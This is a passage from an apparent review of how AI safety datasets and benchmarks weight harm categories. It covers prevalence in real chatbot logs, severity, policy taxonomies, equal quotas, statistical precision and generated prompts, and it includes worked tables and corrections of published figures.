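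The platform matters too. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from several chatbots, reports that the moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues warn that the WildChat service may have attracted people who wanted anonymity, and that links to it circulated on Reddit. A few persistent users can also shift the totals. "Narotica", a jailbreak that makes the chatbot write erotic stories, appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 each.

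In LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B contained a flagged user message, compared with 3% for the smaller Vicuna-13B, the website's default. People looking for erotica may have preferred the larger model, or someone may have submitted prompts to it in bulk. Either way, the public has no fixed rate of flagged conversations, because the rate depends partly on which model people use.

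A small example shows how much the choice between equal shares and real requests as the reference matters. Suppose two datasets each have 1,000 prompts across the five moderation categories, with dataset A following the LMSYS mix and dataset B split evenly. The last two rows give each dataset's total variation distance from the two references. The LMSYS reference uses each category's share of all category labels.

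| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 490 | 200 |
| Harassment | 310 | 200 |
| Violence | 140 | 200 |
| Hate | 50 | 200 |
| Self-harm | 10 | 200 |
| Distance from equal shares | 0.40 | 0 |
| Distance from the LMSYS mix | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Dataset A is badly skewed when compared with equal shares for each category and almost perfect when compared with real conversations, while the reverse is true of dataset B. However, dataset A has only ten prompts on self-harm, too few to measure how a model behaves on that topic. A sample proportional to real conversations gives the least information about the rarest harms, some of which are among the most serious.

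*You Shouldn't Have Asked* combines the two references. Its test set began with 140 prompts, ten in each of 14 categories, and added 60 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with a cap on each category so that frequent harms would not dominate. The test set therefore includes some wording from real users but doesn't reflect how often each harm appears in their conversations.

### Multiplying failure rates by prevalence

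*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* offers a way to take real use into account without changing the benchmark. Its reviewers multiply a model's failure rate in each category by the category's prevalence, the share of real messages that fall in it:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The result estimates how many harmful replies a model would give per user message if it refused real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts. The reviewers illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They took its refusal rates from *AIR-Bench 2024*, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and the prevalences from WildChat.

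Their printed table contains an error that changes its main result. The next table gives the printed inputs and results alongside a recalculation, with all frequencies per 100,000 messages.

| Category | Refusal rate as printed | Prevalence | Result as printed | Result from the printed inputs | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hate, toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
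| Violence, extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

The first two rows are correct apart from rounding. In the other two, the printed refusal rates give the printed results only if the two prevalences are swapped. Violence is the most frequent harm in the printed results, but recalculating from the printed inputs puts sexual content first, at about 9 harmful replies per 1,000 messages, compared with 1.5 for violence.

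The prevalences match those that Zhao and colleagues published, so they are not the mistake. A larger table of 20 models in the review's appendix gives Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate as 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, so the short table swapped the refusal rates and the results of these two categories but left the prevalences in place. The correct frequencies are about 11.5 per 1,000 messages for sexual content and 1.2 per 1,000 for violence. The main text of the review repeats the error, so a reader who stops there would conclude that violence is the most common exposure, when sexual content is almost ten times as common.

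Sexual content also ranks above violence for the other 19 models, by a factor of about 5 to 14 across all 20. The reviewers note that the method preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but not for an overall score. Averaged equally over the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of the prompts and Llama 3 8B refused 83%. Weighting by prevalence instead, by adding up the calibrated frequencies, gives about 20 harmful replies per 1,000 messages for Opus and 14 for Llama. Opus does worse on this measure because it refused fewer of the sexual prompts (69% against 80%).

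These prevalences are rough estimates. Zhao and colleagues also state that 88.5% of flagged user messages were sexual, which would be about 5.4% of all user messages, not 5.93%. They ran a second classifier, Detoxify, which flagged 8.12% of user messages, while the moderation tool flagged 6.05%. Only 3.73% were flagged by both. A flagged message may also be a request for adult fiction, which some developers allow. These problems are too small to put violence ahead of sexual content, but they make small differences between categories meaningless.

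### The natural share of unsafe items

Some evidence suggests that training on a natural distribution works better than training on a balanced one, but it concerns the balance between safe and unsafe prompts rather than among harm categories. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to recognise unsafe prompts written in Taiwan. They trained one version on 16,267 prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe, and another on 2,336 prompts, half of them unsafe.

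| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe | 0.992 | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.002 |
| 50% unsafe | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.009 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the model caught. The first version has a higher F1 and fewer false alarms, but the margin is tiny. The test set had 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe, so these rates correspond to one false alarm and eight missed prompts for the first version, and five of each for the other. Chu and colleagues call the differences between their training variants relatively small.

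The experiment also changed the amount of data. Both versions had about 1,170 unsafe prompts, but the balanced one had about 1,170 safe prompts instead of 15,100. The additional safe examples may explain the lower rate of false alarms. Chu and colleagues chose the 7.18% share of unsafe prompts to resemble the proportion in ToxicChat's real conversations, rather than measuring it directly from Taiwanese chatbot use. Annotators labelled as unsafe only 48 of about 21,000 unique prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot. Another 621 unsafe prompts came from an online forum, and a language model generated the remaining 633.

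The comparison varied only the ratio of safe to unsafe items, so it provides no evidence on whether a guard model's data should contain more fraud than self-harm prompts. A developer could reasonably want unsafe prompts to be as common as they are in real use, but split equally among the harm categories.

### Severity

Weighting categories by prevalence alone would give self-harm almost no weight. With the corrected figures for Claude 3 Haiku, harmful replies about sexual content would be about 1,000 times as common as those about self-harm. For the two categories to count equally, someone would have to judge a harmful reply about self-harm about 1,000 times as serious as one about sexual content. Some people would accept that ratio for a reply that gives a lethal method but not for one that is merely tactless, and the self-harm category could include both.

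Severity is therefore the strongest argument for including rare harms, but few benchmarks measure it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks it covers distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

The reviewers estimate risk as the failure rate multiplied by prevalence and severity. They work through an example about copyright on a platform with 3.65 million queries a year:

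- GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted material in 0.6% of HarmBench's jailbreak tests.
- About 1% of WildChat conversations contain a well-known jailbreak, which stands in for the share of queries that seek copyrighted text in this way.
- About 0.2% of copyright complaints lead to a lawsuit.
- A typical award of damages in the US is $31,591.

Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year, which the reviewers report as an order of magnitude, $10,000. They present the calculation as an illustration, and its inputs are weak. Most of the counted jailbreaks have names that point to erotica, such as "Narotica" and "NsfwGPT", so they are weak evidence about copyright. The typical award is also an average on a logarithmic scale, whereas an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few awards in the millions make much larger. If awards follow the bell-shaped curve on that scale that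 the review's cut-off points imply, the ordinary average is around 13 times higher. For harms with rare but extreme outcomes, a category's weight depends mostly on the cases with the least data.

Mental health harms have no common unit like money, so the reviewers built a small benchmark on American teenagers and, with experts' help, converted the action levels of a clinical assessment tool into severity scores of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They took the relative frequency of each problem from a health survey of teenagers, which avoids the bias in who chooses to use an anonymous chatbot. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave poor replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it had 59% of the assumed usage and Claude had 3%. These figures are estimates of exposure, not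 counts of people harmed.

### Policy and law

A developer's policy or the law can supply a list of harms that a dataset should cover. The taxonomy of *AIR-Bench 2024* contains 314 risks taken from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, grouped at one level into 45 categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* also maps three earlier benchmarks, HEx-PHI, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, onto those categories, and reports that 21 of the 45 were each covered by at most one of the three. This reference is easier to defend than a research team's own list because an auditor can point to the rule behind each category.

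Laws and company policies are much more useful for finding empty categories than for deciding how large each category should be. A regulation that forbids both stalking and tax fraud doesn't specify how many prompts a dataset should have about each. Counting clauses wouldn't solve this, because a subject with ten detailed rules would get ten times the weight of one with a single broad rule. Company policies also reflect companies' own concerns, including lawsuits, which may help explain why copyright is prominent in some benchmarks.

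Policies also change. When OpenAI began to judge replies instead of requests, as Yuan and colleagues describe, it also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to be based on whether a reply would materially help someone do harm. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse a question about the methods car thieves use, but under the new one it may describe them in broad terms. A dataset made to teach the old policy would have too many refusals in its crime category under the new one, even if its category counts stayed the same.

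The same words can also be acceptable in one place and harmful in another. For example, Chu and colleagues note that prompts about same-sex marriage might need different labels in Taiwan and Singapore. In their tests, the strict setting of another guard model, Qwen3Guard, wrongly flagged 21 safe Taiwanese prompts, 18 of them about politics. A reference based on one country's rules can therefore overstate the number of harmful items in data from another.

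### Where a model fails now

A developer who wants to improve a particular model has a practical reason to ignore all of these reference points and collect more data on the harms it handles badly. The mix would then depend on the model. If each category's share of the new training data matched its share of the model's failures to refuse on AIR-Bench, the data for Claude 3 Haiku would be 47% on sexual content and 5% on self-harm. For DBRX, an open model that refused far less often, it would be 22% on sexual content and 26% on self-harm.

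| Category | Claude 3 Haiku: failure rate | Share of new data | DBRX: failure rate | Share of new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 5% | 72.2% | 26% |
| Hate, toxicity | 4.9% | 12% | 59.3% | 21% |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 47% | 61.5% | 22% |
| Violence, extremism | 15.2% | 36% | 83.9% | 30% |

The users of a public dataset have different models, which fail in different ways, so no single set of failures can serve as its reference. The right mix also changes after each round of training. And a developer can find a model's failures only with a test that covers every category well, so the benchmark still needs the same number of examples in each category.

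Tran and colleagues' results on adult content showed that a high failure rate does not always mean a category needs more data. The rates in the table also count every reply that is not a refusal as a failure, even though a supportive answer would be better than a refusal for a person who discloses suicidal thoughts. A developer who collected data to raise the refusal rate on self-harm could therefore make the model worse for the users most at risk.

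## How have dataset makers tried to balance the categories?

Dataset makers can set an equal quota for every harm, cut the largest categories, state which harms they leave out, or let annotators name harms that the taxonomy lacks. Each remedy has a drawback, and several require new prompts about the rarer harms, which some makers generate with language models.

### Equal quotas

SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of its 44 categories. HEx-PHI has 30 in each of its 11 categories, and CatQA has 50 in each of its 11, with ten in each of five subcategories.

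A quota works only if the makers can fill the rarest category, so Xie and colleagues had to write many new prompts. Only 26 of the 440 final prompts (5.9%) are identical to prompts in the earlier datasets. The team phrased every request as an instruction, so a question taken from an older dataset would no longer match its source, and some of the other 414 prompts may be reworded rather than original. The team also measured word overlap and concluded that a substantial proportion of the prompts are new or heavily altered.

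The main cost of small quotas is precision. If a model refuses a share p of n prompts, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for its true refusal rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table shows the interval for a model that refuses 80% of the prompts in test sets of different sizes.

| Prompts | Where this size occurs | Refused | 95% interval |
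|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One SORRY-Bench category or CatQA subcategory | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 30 | One HEx-PHI category | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 50 | One CatQA category | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 250 | Invented example | 200 | 75% to 84% |
| 440 | All of SORRY-Bench | 352 | 76% to 83% |

SORRY-Bench therefore measures overall refusal fairly precisely but gives only a rough estimate for any single category. If one model refuses eight of the ten self-harm prompts and another refuses five, their true rates could easily be the same. Estimating the refusal rate in every category to within about five percentage points would take roughly 250 prompts each, or 11,000 in total. These estimates assume that the prompts are a random sample of possible requests about a harm, but the makers chose them by hand, so the real uncertainty is larger.

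Ten prompts are enough to reveal extreme differences in refusal rates. A model that refuses all ten has a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%, and one that refuses none has an interval of 0% to 28%. Xie and colleagues found that most models answered requests for legal advice, while all but a few refused most harassment requests. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

CatQA's larger categories can still be too small to show whether a modest improvement is real. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used CatQA to test a method that steers a model away from harmful answers by changing its internal activations. Their percentages are consistent with 40 test questions per category. In the adult content category, unsafe responses from a Llama 2 model fell from 70% to 60%, which would be a difference of four responses and could be chance. Unsafe responses from a Llama 3 model fell from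 87.5% to zero, a much clearer effect, but its answers also became considerably less coherent.

SORRY-Bench adds 20 variations of every prompt, including slang, misspellings, persuasive appeals, ciphers and translations. This gives 210 replies per category instead of ten, all based on the same ten requests. The variations show how much a model's behaviour depends on wording, but they don't cover more of the harm in each category.

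Errors in judging the replies also affect scores more in small categories. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned small judge models on human labels and report over 80% agreement with people, but one wrong verdict still moves a category's score by ten percentage points.

### Cutting the large categories

A maker of training data can start with a large collection and discard items from the most common categories. *DT-Guard*, which trains a guard model, began with 1,918,565 samples from existing safety datasets. A language model, GLM-5.1, gave each sample a safety label and one of nine risk types. Samples stayed if this safety label matched the original, and GLM-5.1 judged the rest three more times. When all three judgements agreed on the new label, experts checked it. Samples with split judgements became "borderline".

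The quality checks in *DT-Guard* left 1,121,574 samples, and balancing reduced these to 811,897, a cut of about 28%. The team removed some samples to reach a target ratio of safe, unsafe and borderline items, and others to limit the most common risk types. The final number of safe samples is exactly 450,000, which looks like a cap. *DT-Guard* doesn't break down the discarded samples, so a reader can't tell how many were about discrimination, for example, or whether those were near-copies or added useful variety.

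The resulting mix is also unequal, with discrimination and illegal activities still among the frequent risk types and politically sensitive content still sparse.

The finished guard model, which has 4 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 0.878 across 17 tests of prompts and responses, compared with 0.858 for the strongest rival, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. However, no experiment measured how much the balancing contributed. *DT-Guard* compared seven versions of the model to separate the effects of intent labels, written reasoning and two rounds of extra training on difficult samples, but none of the comparisons used the unbalanced data. The reported scores measure only whether the model could tell safe from unsafe text, so they would not reveal an improvement on a rare risk type.

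A later training round may have changed the mix again. It repeated samples that the model had misjudged in all three attempts, which shifts the data towards samples that are hard for the model, regardless of risk type. This round raised the average F1 from 0.860 to 0.864.

To isolate the effect of balancing, the team could train a second model on 811,897 samples drawn at random from the filtered collection, with the same ratio of safe to unsafe items, and compare the two models on each risk type. Weighting examples, as Campbell and colleagues did, would avoid discarding data, but it gives the few examples in a small category more influence on the model without adding variety.

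### Stating the scope

Makers can also leave some harms out and say so. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a preliminary benchmark from an industry and academic consortium. Its taxonomy has 13 hazards, but the benchmark tests only seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, hate, and suicide and self-harm. It does not test privacy, specialised advice, intellectual property, elections, defamation or sexual content. Vidgen and colleagues left these six out because testing them was not yet feasible, and planned to add them later. MLCommons renamed the benchmark AILuminate for version 1.0, released in December 2024, which covers 12 hazards, including privacy but not elections.

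Because the v0.5 paper states its scope, readers know that a good grade does not cover privacy. But a benchmark's makers can only declare gaps that they have thought of as hazards. None of the 13 categories is for manipulation, although scams fall under non-violent crimes. Vidgen and colleagues exclude purely psychological harm, such as emotional abuse, from violent crimes. They also leave out requests that are harmful only in some contexts, such as asking how to convince people that one is right, a question that could come from a salesperson or a predator.

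The seven tests contain 43,090 prompts, made by inserting 725 short phrases into templates. For example, "make a bomb" can become a question about how to make one or a statement that the user once made one.

| Hazard | Phrases | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 100 | 27,250 |
| Violent crimes | 105 | 5,110 |
| Non-violent crimes | 120 | 2,530 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 110 | 2,290 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 100 | 2,050 |
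| Sex-related crimes | 100 | 2,050 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 90 | 1,810 |

The phrases are almost balanced, with an imbalance ratio of 1.3. The prompts have a ratio of 15, and 63% of them are about hate, mostly because the templates repeat each hateful phrase with the names of many groups. The extra hate prompts help check whether a model treats those groups alike, but they don't mean that the benchmark covers more kinds of hate than kinds of self-harm.

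Vidgen and colleagues keep the hate prompts from dominating the result by grading each hazard separately. The overall grade is the worst of the seven hazard grades, so a model can't make up for poor answers about self-harm with good answers about hate. Other benchmarks with uneven categories could adopt this rule without discarding any prompts.

The rule makes the overall grade sensitive to errors in any one test. The best grade requires at most 0.1% unsafe replies, which allows 27 in the hate test but only one in the self-harm test. Llama Guard, which judged the replies, was not accurate enough for such a strict limit. Human annotators confirmed only 358 (54%) of a sample of 660 replies it had flagged as unsafe. Two false alarms would be enough to deny a model the best grade on self-harm.

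Vidgen and colleagues also tried to write prompts that each belong to exactly one hazard, to avoid counting any prompt twice. As a result, the benchmark has no weapons prompts that involve terrorism, even though the two subjects often occur together.

### Harms outside the list

*Aegis2.0* let annotators choose "Other" and describe a harm in their own words if it didn't fit the 12 core categories, which included suicide and self-harm, privacy and violence. The researchers then grouped these descriptions into nine additional categories, including fraud and deception, malware, copyright, unauthorised advice and manipulation. With a fixed list, annotators would have had to put these harms in the nearest category or discard them.

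A dataset can add a harm category and still have few examples of it. *Aegis2.0* describes its nine new categories as sparse. Some core categories were also short of data, and the team was collecting more on threats and on sexual content involving minors.

They also tested whether listing the new categories helped a guard model. They trained one version with all the category names in its instructions and another with only the core names and "Other". Both versions used the same training examples and the same safe or unsafe labels. The table shows the average F1 on four tests from other datasets, with and without an additional 5,200 refusals written by a language model in the training data.

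| Training data | Core names only | All names |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added refusals | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| With the added refusals | 0.813 | 0.808 |

The longer list improved scores only without the added refusals. Even then, most of the gain came from one of the four tests, and the score on another fell, so the evidence that a more detailed list improves detection is weak. The experiment also didn't test the effect of more examples in the nine categories, because it changed only the names.

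Another test measured how well the guard model handled categories that its developers defined only after training. F1 was 0.72 for financial advice, 0.88 for legal advice, 0.90 for medical advice and 0.70 for requests for unsuitable images. Adding 1,080 dialogues that teach a model to keep to a set topic raised all four scores, to between 0.75 and 0.94. However, the training data probably contained some similar prompts, because "unauthorised advice" was one of the nine harms that annotators had written in. The test prompts were also synthetic.

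In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model for text and images to name harm categories missing from its instructions. During training, they randomly removed categories from the list in those instructions. When the correct category was missing, the model earned one reward for recognising this and another based on how similar its proposed name was to a set of synonyms for the removed category. Human experts comparing pairs of proposed names preferred the one with the higher similarity reward more than 80% of the time.

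For the tests, Yu and colleagues removed half of the categories from each taxonomy. The table gives results on three sets of text. "Spotting" is the F1 score, out of 100, for recognising that no listed category fits. "Naming" is the average reward for the proposed name, rescaled to a maximum of 100.

| Test set | Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | ProGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Spotting | 32 | 36 | 64 |
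| Aegis 2.0 | Naming | 16 | 1 | 20 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Spotting | 28 | 34 | 68 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Naming | 36 | 9 | 29 |
| ProGuard's own text | Spotting | 17 | 32 | 57 |
| ProGuard's own text | Naming | 11 | 0 | 33 |

The two general-purpose models tended to force harmful prompts into one of the remaining categories. ProGuard-7B was much better at detecting that a category was missing, but the names it proposed were often poor. Its naming score ranged from 6 to 33 across all seven test sets, including those with images. Such a model could collect prompts for people to review when they extend a taxonomy, but people would still have to name the new categories.

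The tests are also easier than recognising a truly new harm. Yu and colleagues removed categories from the list in the instructions, but the model's training data still contained examples of many of the same harms. Part of that data came from Aegis 2.0, one of the test taxonomies. The results show that the model can recognise a familiar harm that the list omits, but not whether it can recognise one that nobody has yet described.

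### Prompts written by language models

A language model can write a fixed number of prompts for each harm and fill small categories much faster than people can. Vidgen and colleagues considered this for the MLCommons benchmark but decided to write the phrases by hand, to cover hazards and types of request consistently. They planned to add generated prompts later, with human checks. They acknowledge that handwritten prompts may also be unrealistic, because they had no reliable data on how people encounter these harms.

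*Aegis2.0* provides some evidence on whether generated prompts resemble those from other sources. It uses a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, to compare its dataset with WildGuardMix, whose training data is 85% GPT-4 output. Both datasets have many prompts about hacking, hate speech and crime. *Aegis2.0* has more about racism, immigration, elections, relationships and pirated files, while WildGuardMix has more about the environment, finance, education and particular companies.

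The difference could come from GPT-4's instructions rather than a general limit on what it writes. *Aegis2.0* is also an imperfect sample of real use. It reports taking potentially harmful prompts from real interactions, but its sources included the crowdworkers' HH dataset and a collection made with AI-assisted red-teaming.

Generating data did not clearly fix the shortages in WildGuardMix. *Aegis2.0* reports that suicide and self-harm and the sexual abuse of children are poorly represented in it, but Bennion and colleagues' uncertain finding is that it has many self-harm prompts. The evidence in *Aegis2.0* is also weak, because neither harm is among the five topics it lists as the main gaps in WildGuardMix. Settling the matter would require labeling a sample of the prompts by hand.

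Generated data can also carry legal restrictions. *Aegis2.0* avoided GPT-4 output because GPT-4's terms limit commercial use, and used models with more permissive licences to write its responses and refusals.

A more direct test of realism would be to train a classifier to distinguish generated prompts from real ones about the same harm, as Kumar and colleagues did to distinguish their training prompts from their test prompts. A score near 0.5 would mean the classifier found no consistent difference. But the test needs many real prompts about each harm, and dataset makers usually generate prompts because they don't have enough real ones.
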